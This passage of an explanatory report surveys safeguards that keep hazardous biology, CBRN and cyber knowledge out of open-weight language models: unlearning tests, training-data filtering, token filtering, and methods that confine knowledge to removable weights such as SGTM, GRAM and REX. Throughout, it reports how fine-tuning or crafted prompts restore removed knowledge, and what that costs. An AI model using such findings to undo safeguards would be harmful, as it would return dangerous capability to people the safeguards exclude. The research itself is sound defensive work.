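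Developers of a defence also choose which tests to report, and they often improve the defence until it passes them. Outside testers will try other training data and settings, and spend more time on the attack. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for open-weight models, notes that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

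An average over many attempts can hide the same weakness, because someone trying to recover the knowledge needs only one successful attempt. *RepSelect* (2026), which introduces another relearning-resistant method, reports the worst result at any point during ten passes of fine-tuning and includes an attack designed with knowledge of how the defence works. A fair test would include both results for several kinds of training text, along with the number of steps and the computing power used, so that readers can judge who has the resources to undo the safeguard.

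It would also report the model's general ability before and after fine-tuning, to catch collapses like TAR's, and would check written answers as well as multiple-choice scores. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes specially constructed prompts that restored much of an RMU model's WMDP score, although the model's written answers were often wrong. A recovered score can therefore overstate how much useful help has returned.

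Finally, the tester should give the same fine-tuning to the original model and to a model that never learned the material. The original model's score shows how high the score could go, and any gain in the other model is what the fine-tuning itself teaches. Without the model that never learned the material, the tester couldn't tell whether a rise from 26% to 36% meant that a tenth of the answers had been hidden in the weights or that any model would have learned them from the same text.

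## How filtering the training data keeps knowledge out

Unlearning is meant to make a model match one that never learned the material. A developer can instead keep a model from learning it by removing the relevant documents from the training data before pretraining. Fine-tuning can still teach the model the subject, but there is no earlier knowledge to restore.

No filter finds every relevant document. Even a modest model trains on hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers sort them with programs that need little computing power but make mistakes. These programs miss some dangerous documents, and the model learns a little from each. They also remove some harmless ones, so the model loses some legitimate knowledge. The developer may not discover these mistakes until it has paid for a full training run.

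### A blocklist followed by a classifier

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a detailed account of such a filter and its effects. The filter first runs a quick search for suspicious words, then more closely examines the documents that contain them.

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. A large language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers that WMDP's creators had marked as relevant to its biology questions. The blocklist leaves out candidates that were too common in other biology papers. A program then flags any document that contains at least two of the listed terms. This text search takes almost no computation, and it left about 92% of the documents in the main training collection unflagged.

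In the second stage, a small language model estimates the probability that each flagged document is relevant. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the examples that experts had labelled were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture, a news story or an exam. The team therefore used a language model to rewrite papers in those styles, and a larger one to label about 75,000 web pages.

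The classifier removes a document if any passage in it scores above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%. At this very cautious threshold, it removed 5.0% of documents in the final stage of training, while a threshold of 50% would have removed 2.0%. Building and running both stages of the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are relevant. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. It caught nearly all the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were harmless.

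Both figures probably overstate how well the blocklist works. More than a third of the test documents were relevant. The share in ordinary web text is much lower, so harmless documents would make up more of what the blocklist flags. The blocklist had also already flagged the web pages that the language model labelled for the test, so those pages couldn't be used to measure how many relevant pages the blocklist misses.

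The classifier makes up for some of the blocklist's low precision. In the final stage of training, it cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged.

### What the filtered models lost

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and questions with answers. The filtered models were trained on some documents a second time to replace the removed text, so every model had the same amount of training.

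O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filters. The Strong Filter removed everything the blocklist flagged. The Weak Filter did the same in the main stage of training but also used the classifier in the final stage, which kept more harmless science in the data.

| | No filter | Weak Filter | Strong Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage (%) | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Documents removed, final stage (%) | 0 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
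| WMDP biology, all questions (%) | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions (%) | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately (%) | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects (%) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests (%) | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The guessing formula implies that the unfiltered model answered about 37% of the full set of biology questions without guessing, and the filtered models answered 20% to 22% that way. Some of that 20% to 22% probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests. When the models had to rate each answer separately, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But they scored 34% to 35% on the questions that other models couldn't guess, so they may have kept some relevant knowledge.

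A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the model with less practice in that format. To check this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the Weak Filter model extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents without the blocked biology. Both models' scores rose by about two points, leaving the gap between them unchanged, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

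The filters did little harm to general ability. The Strong Filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average of the four general tests by about half a point. The Weak Filter appears to have raised the average, but the gain is too narrow to count as a benefit of filtering, because almost all of it came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

These averages are weak evidence about closely related subjects, where RMU did most of its damage. The team tested harmless biology separately with high school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with WMDP. The blocklist also contained broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A filtered model may therefore know much less than an unfiltered one about some ordinary areas of medicine and virology.

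The unfiltered model also contained fairly little biology knowledge. The team trained it only until it scored about 50% on WMDP biology, and spent the rest of its budget on the filtered versions. By comparison, Yi-34B, one of the models in the original RMU experiments, scored 75% before unlearning.

### Anthropic's experiment with CBRN text

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about CBRN weapons. They began by comparing six ways of detecting it:

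- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that judged each document against written rules
- two versions of a method that compares how well an ordinary model and a specialised CBRN model predict the document
- a very cheap classifier based on single words and pairs of words
- a search for names associated with CBRN weapons

They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It produced the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions and the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They then gave each classifier except the name search an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

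$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96 out of a possible 1, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire training collection, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the main scan. They also tried combining it with either Sonnet or the name search, and trained new models on the text that each filter let through.

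Adding Sonnet, the best classifier on the test, produced the worst filter. The resulting model did slightly better on the CBRN questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Sonnet had written for the test. If so, a developer can't choose a filter by its classifier score alone and has to train models to find out whether the filter works. The name search didn't consistently improve the filter either, so Chen and colleagues chose the small model by itself.

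This classifier gives each document a score for harmfulness, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

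None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop at that threshold. The tests covered general knowledge, natural science, prose, computer code and mathematics, although the mathematics results varied unpredictably between thresholds. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold after measuring the effects of several, so the result may look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

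By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' Weak Filter reduced the WMDP biology score by about 42% and their Strong Filter by about 46%. The comparison is rough because the models and the mix of questions differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above guessing, so filtering had little room to lower its score. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that a filter can preserve harmless chemistry and biology knowledge than that it can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model that would otherwise have much of it. Chen and colleagues left the effect of fine-tuning to future work.

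### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents cannot remove just one sentence on food poisoning from an article about farming. It has to either keep the article, which lets the model learn from that sentence, or discard the article and lose its information about farming.

In January 2026, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford University and the independent researcher Alec Radford tested a finer filter that removed individual tokens (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). They had reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped develop, had picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

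The models were too small to learn much about weapons, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

To label individual tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training text would have taken too much computing power, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. This classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish a biological virus from a computer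 virus.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways to handle medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as part of the passage but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. This hides more of the medical content but leaves gaps in the sentence.

In models with 521 million weights, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford then trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect in terms of computing:

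$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}.$$

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. As Rathi and Radford used more computing power for training, filtered models improved at medicine much more slowly than unfiltered ones. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but even the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Filtering also became much less effective when they deliberately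 mislabelled some of the tokens.

Other tests confirmed the loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When models wrote their own answers to common health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less common, and document filtering had a weaker effect. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

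The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned by the end of pretraining. It doesn't mean that teaching the model medicine afterwards would take 7,000 times as much work, and filtering had a much smaller effect in the fine-tuning results.

### How much fine-tuning filtered models resist

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the expert-selected biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The longest run they found in earlier work on comparable models was 3,000 steps. They compared the filtered models with models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, the extension of RMU that disrupts a model's processing of chosen subjects.

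The models with circuit breaking soon scored as well on WMDP biology as the model with no safeguard. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored clearly below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues count this as resistance because they define a resistant model as one that stays below the unfiltered model's score. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

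The two methods differed even more clearly when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text from a general encyclopedia. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. In the earlier experiments on RMU, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's score. Adapting a filtered model for customer service won't accidentally bring back dangerous knowledge, and neither will fine-tuning it only to stop it refusing.

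O'Brien and colleagues used only a few fine-tuning settings, and the results for TAR showed how much a safeguard's apparent strength can depend on those settings. They acknowledge that other methods would probably recover more knowledge than theirs did.

Document filtering looks less effective in Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test. They measured how much medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They included an RMU model as the unlearning baseline and chose the fine-tuning setting that worked fastest on each model.

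| Safeguard, 1.8 billion weights | Fine-tuning text needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times as much |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times as much |

The often-quoted result that token filtering is about ten times as robust as unlearning applies only to removal. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, was only slightly more robust than the unlearning method RMU.

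The two experiments' results differ partly because they measured different things. Rathi and Radford waited for complete recovery, and the RMU model recovered most of its ability almost immediately but took longer to recover the rest. The filtered models improved gradually from the start. A measure of partial recovery would probably have shown a larger advantage for document filtering. The experiments also used different subjects, different unlearning methods and models of very different sizes, so neither multiple is a reliable guide to how a large commercial model would behave.

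### Going beyond ignorance

A filtered model is ignorant of a subject but can still learn it. Some researchers have tried to make learning harder as well.

O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a filtered model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the expert-selected papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the data for the final stage of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the model's WMDP score. They suspect that even false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. The errors also didn't form a consistent set of beliefs that the model could learn in place of the truth.

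Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing the knowledge directly. They used gradient ascent, the unlearning technique that trains a model to get worse at predicting chosen text. They alternated it with ordinary pretraining on filtered text instead of applying it to a finished model. Their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

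The suppressed model was harder to teach the material than a model that had never learned it, so developers can hope for more from removal than had seemed possible. Glarou and Jaggi also found that the trade-off between resistance and general ability improved as models got larger. However, they too used medicine as a stand-in, and a model with one billion weights is very small.

### Why reversing a filter can still be cheap

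Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimated in 2026 that reversing the filter on the 6.9-billion-weight model would cost less than $100. They based this on the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues had reported. One full fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, which rents for about $5 an hour, so a run costs about $50.

The estimate slightly overstates what $50 would buy. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one after that much training, so the recovery was only partial. But even if a full recovery took ten times as much training, it would cost only about $500.

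Filtering can be far more durable than other safeguards and still take little compute to reverse, because the other safeguards are so weak. Most fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a method can last ten times as long and still fail within a day. The longest test used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the model's pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

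Maiwald and colleagues' estimate also assumes that the person already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Getting the data may be the main obstacle. Based on the cost of developing WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

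One experiment supports the view that data quality matters. Researchers fine-tuned models on the removed documents that the classifier had rated most relevant. These documents raised WMDP scores less than the same amount of text from the expert-selected papers. But nobody has measured how much effort it takes to build a dangerous collection, or how well a model would learn from a poor one. The argument that data is the bottleneck is plausible, and most of the case for filtering open-weight models depends on it.

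Filtering protects best against people who have neither the hazardous data nor the expertise to judge it. But it doesn't stop a model from using hazardous material that someone includes in the prompt.

Cheap relearning helps developers because it weakens Anthropic's objection that filtering leaves a company with one fixed model. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect appears early in training, and argue that a developer could train the missing subject back into a copy of the filtered model at reasonable cost. The company could then offer the filtered version to the public and the restored version to trusted users. Rathi and Radford expect the same process to remain quite expensive for an attacker. That is harder to reconcile with an estimate of under $100, although that estimate is for a different model and a narrower subject.

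### Filtering in released models

Several companies have reported filtering harmful content out of the training data for models they have released. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements about Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and their summary of the work adds OpenAI's gpt-oss. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these companies had explained exactly what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the effect. Chen and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiment in more detail, but it involved research models rather than a product.

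Companies have reasons to keep this information private, since describing the training data could help competitors and expose the company to copyright lawsuits. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a released model has had anything like the filtering in these experiments.

"Harmful content" can also mean abusive or toxic language, and filtering that out may not make a model safer in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that answering a technical question takes precise facts, which come from a small number of documents. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost anywhere.

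When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI instead tested how dangerous the finished gpt-oss model could become. Before releasing the weights in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, whose weights OpenAI had not released and which it had rated below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss might be slightly, but not substantially, more capable in biology than existing open-weight models.

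This kind of test measures what someone could do with the weights, which is what matters most for a release. Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough OpenAI's test was because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, OpenAI described extensive fine-tuning without giving the number of examples or steps. The comparison with o3 also can't show how much the filter contributed, since the two models differed in many other ways.

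## How knowledge can be confined to removable parts of a model

Filters miss some dangerous text, and a filtered model has the same gaps for every user. Knowledge localisation addresses both problems. The developer leaves the dangerous text in the training data but trains the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a designated part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for approved users.

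### Gradient routing

During training, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, a number showing how much a small change to that weight would raise or lower the model's error. It then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a "mask" that depends on the passage the model is training on. Where the mask is 1, that part of the network learns from the passage as usual. Where it is 0, that part learns nothing from the passage, though it still helps to predict the text.

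In one method for removing a subject, researchers add extra neurons, the network's simple processing units, to some layers. They train the model from scratch, routing what it learns from chosen text to the new neurons. They then delete those neurons and briefly train the remaining network on harmless text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a very small model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When they labelled every such story, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity. When they left some of the stories unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. However,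 the more text they routed, the worse the model became at predicting the other stories.

They also tried virology, in a model with 700 million weights. They routed only 20 virology-related words, deleted the marked neurons, repaired the model and then retrained it on two biology passages. Its error on similar biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the routing had affected more than those words. But retraining on only two passages is a very weak test of whether the model can relearn the subject.

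### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The developer marks a small part of every layer. In the largest test, the marked part of each layer was one of the 32 attention heads, which relate the words of a passage to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the part thought to store facts. Training then treats the classifier's three groups of text differently.

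| Text | Marked weights during prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in the forget domain | On | Marked weights only |
| Clearly outside the forget domain | Off | Unmarked weights only |
| Uncertain | On | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the marked weights to zero.

Letting the forget text update only the marked weights keeps labelled biology out of the rest of the model. Switching those weights off for ordinary text trains the rest of the model to work without them, so deleting them does less damage. Only some of the ordinary text needs to be handled this way. In the largest test, Shilov and colleagues switched the weights off for 10% of the text outside the forget domain and put the other 90% in the uncertain group.

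The original form of gradient routing blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights that depended on the signal. SGTM calculates every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. In a direct comparison, a model trained with the original form ended up only about as capable as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through its training.

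### Why mislabelled text collects in the marked part

If the classifier fails to recognise a virology article and puts it in the uncertain group, the article can change any weight in the model, but most of what the model learns from it still tends to end up in the marked part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that it happens because the correctly labelled articles have already built up virology knowledge in the marked weights. Those weights are switched on when the model reads the unlabelled article, so they help to predict it. That leaves less error to correct, so training changes the other weights less.

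In one experiment, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely associated with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the marked weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio between these amounts leakage:

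$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest bilingual model, with 64 million weights, SGTM kept leakage to 2% or less even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. If that trend continues, mislabelled text would matter less in large models, but 64 million weights is far too few to be confident that it will.

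Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text changed the marked weights much more, relative to their size, than the unmarked weights. This supports the absorption theory. But the unmarked weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

Absorption also depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. If it confidently labels a virology article as harmless, the training program switches the marked weights off, and only the rest of the model learns from the article. A cautious developer would therefore reserve the "clearly outside" label for text that is very unlikely to contain anything dangerous.

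### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They used topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier, so the labelling errors were real, not artificial. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

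The results were reported as compute penalties. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model could have reached the same prediction error with 99% less computing.

| Subject | SGTM (%) | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| Other subjects | 5 to 6 | −10 | −15 |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. It preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but much less than the weak one. The filtered models improved on other subjects because they read more general text in place of the missing articles. SGTM made general learning about 6% less efficient, which would waste about $6 million on a $100 million training run.

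The team then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as much training text after SGTM as after RMU, but SGTM was no more durable than strict filtering. After weak filtering it took about 6.5 times as much as after RMU, whereas Rathi and Radford had found only a 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering.

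To check that SGTM's durability didn't just reflect a weaker model, Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability was about the same. The SGTM model at first recovered biology faster than the model with the weak filter, then the two converged. This suggests that some of the biology was still in the SGTM model's remaining weights, though hidden, but that SGTM had kept much of it out of them.

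The standard version of SGTM is not much use for serving both approved biologists and the public. Even before deletion, it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so the biologists would get a model that had learned the subject poorly. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%. A developer that wants to serve both groups well would have to accept somewhat less thorough removal.

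### GRAM's separate modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method for producing many versions of a model from one training run. The company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every dual-use field, alongside a large core that handles general knowledge. The output of the expanded layer is the sum of the active parts:

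$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activity entering the layer, $E_1$ is the core, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. A developer could switch off every module for the general public, leaving only $E_1(h_{\text{in}})$, and add the output of the virology module for a vetted virology laboratory.

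Four modules, each either on or off, give $2^4 = 16$ configurations. Producing all of them by filtering would take 16 training runs.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module learns from every batch of this text, but the core learns from only some batches. In the main experiment, the training program froze the core for about half of them. Freezing the core more often keeps virology knowledge in the module more effectively, but also makes the model worse at virology when the module is on.

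The core always learns from general text. The program sometimes switches on a random module during this training, so that the model's general performance won't depend on which modules a customer has.

### The compute ratio

Prediction error is hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more computing than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on all the text:

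$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training steps the ordinary model needed to reach this model's error}}{\text{training steps in the ordinary model's full run}}.$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology text is 2.4 after 6,000 steps and 2.2 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has an error of 2.4, its compute ratio is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6. If switching the module on lowers the error to 2.2, the ratio rises to 1. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the model should keep and 0 for everything it should lose.

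No real method gets near 0 in these experiments. In a test of a 200-million-weight model on real dual-use fields, GRAM scored 0.69 on the removed fields. Much of predicting a virology paper depends on grammar and general scientific vocabulary, which the model can learn from other text, so a ratio of 0.69 doesn't mean that it retained 69% of the material. The ratio also doesn't show that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

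### Results with modules on and off

The simplest test used two million children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics their own modules. They then compared GRAM with filtered models and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions more uncertain. The table shows average compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
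|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt. Turning off a module also visibly changed the stories the model wrote. One prompt describes a boy who wakes to a strange whirring noise outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

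The team then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. With its virology module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology text, almost the same as the ordinary model. On average across configurations, switching modules off lowered performance on the removed fields to about the level of separately trained filtered models. General performance hardly changed. The virology module worked just as well when the other three modules were on.

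A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. The developer trains a model on filtered text, freezes it, then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each dual-use field. This also takes about as much computing as one ordinary training run. The LoRA adapters interfered with one another when the team switched on several at once, but a developer with accurate labels and customers who each need only one field may have little reason to choose GRAM.

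GRAM also removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering or LoRA when some labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module on. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the others. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99.

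The team removed those labels at random, which may be an easier test for GRAM than a real classifier's errors. A classifier could miss nearly every document of one kind, such as informal forum posts, leaving the module few labelled examples of that kind to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions. SGTM's Wikipedia test did use a real classifier, which is somewhat reassuring. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also used monitors that systematically missed some cases, in models with eight billion weights, but it aimed to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

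### Larger models and limited relearning tests

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights. They trained larger models on more text and kept the dual-use text at 1% of the general text. At every size, they left virology on and removed the other three fields. As the models grew, their compute ratios on the removed fields fell, while general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Filtering and LoRA showed the same pattern.

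The team suspects that small models improve mainly by learning general language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more field-specific knowledge, so they lose more when a field is missing.

This is encouraging, but the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the fields the team had removed. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. GRAM's virology score at five billion weights did not fit the trend, which the team attributes to a change in how it ran the training.

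The relearning test was small too. The team fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed field, and GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens to test filtered models, 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with substantially more text or computing power could recover part of the knowledge.

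Keeping the amount of text fixed also makes large models look more resistant to having the knowledge restored. The 500,000 tokens equaled about 1.3% of the text the ordinary model had been trained on in each field at 800 million weights, but only about 0.2% at five billion. The results therefore don't show that restoring the same share of the missing knowledge becomes harder as models grow.

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, but the team didn't test whether the models could answer questions about virology or help with laboratory work.

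### Separating single documents

GRAM suits a few broad fields, because each field needs its own module. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue that this approach doesn't scale to millions of separate sources, and that keeping sources apart prevents a model from learning what they have in common.

One method gives each source its own combination of neurons from a common pool, and adds a second set of neurons that learns from every source. Facts that appear in only one source tend to be stored in that source's neurons, while facts that many sources repeat tend to be stored in the second set. Researchers tested this in a model with one billion weights, treating about six million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and left related knowledge almost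 intact.

This is useful for a publisher that wants one article withdrawn. It is less suitable for virology, where many papers repeat the same facts, unless the developer treats all the papers as one source. Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as one source, and the removal withstood fine-tuning that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

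SGTM and GRAM both require the developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published in October 2026, introduces REX, a method that starts with a finished model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts to use.

REX finds the experts that dangerous text activates more than general text does, and adds copies of them to the model. It then trains the copies on dangerous text and the originals on general text, while training the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The dangerous knowledge fades from the originals because nothing reinforces it. The developer then deletes the copies and lightly applies RMU to suppress what remains.

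The researchers tested REX on models with 26 billion to 35 billion weights, much larger than any in the GRAM experiments. They also used WMDP, so the results measure how well the models answer questions, not how well they predict text. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, originally scored 83.2% on WMDP biology. Deleting the new experts lowered that score by 48.4 points and changed the score on MMLU, a general test, by less than three points.

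After another 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. Corrected for guessing, the final scores were about 24% with REX and 71% with RMU alone.

However, REX reattaches the removable experts for this training, so they can absorb dangerous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. It deletes them again before release. A person who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the result is better evidence about a developer's own training than about deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge.

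### From experiments to products

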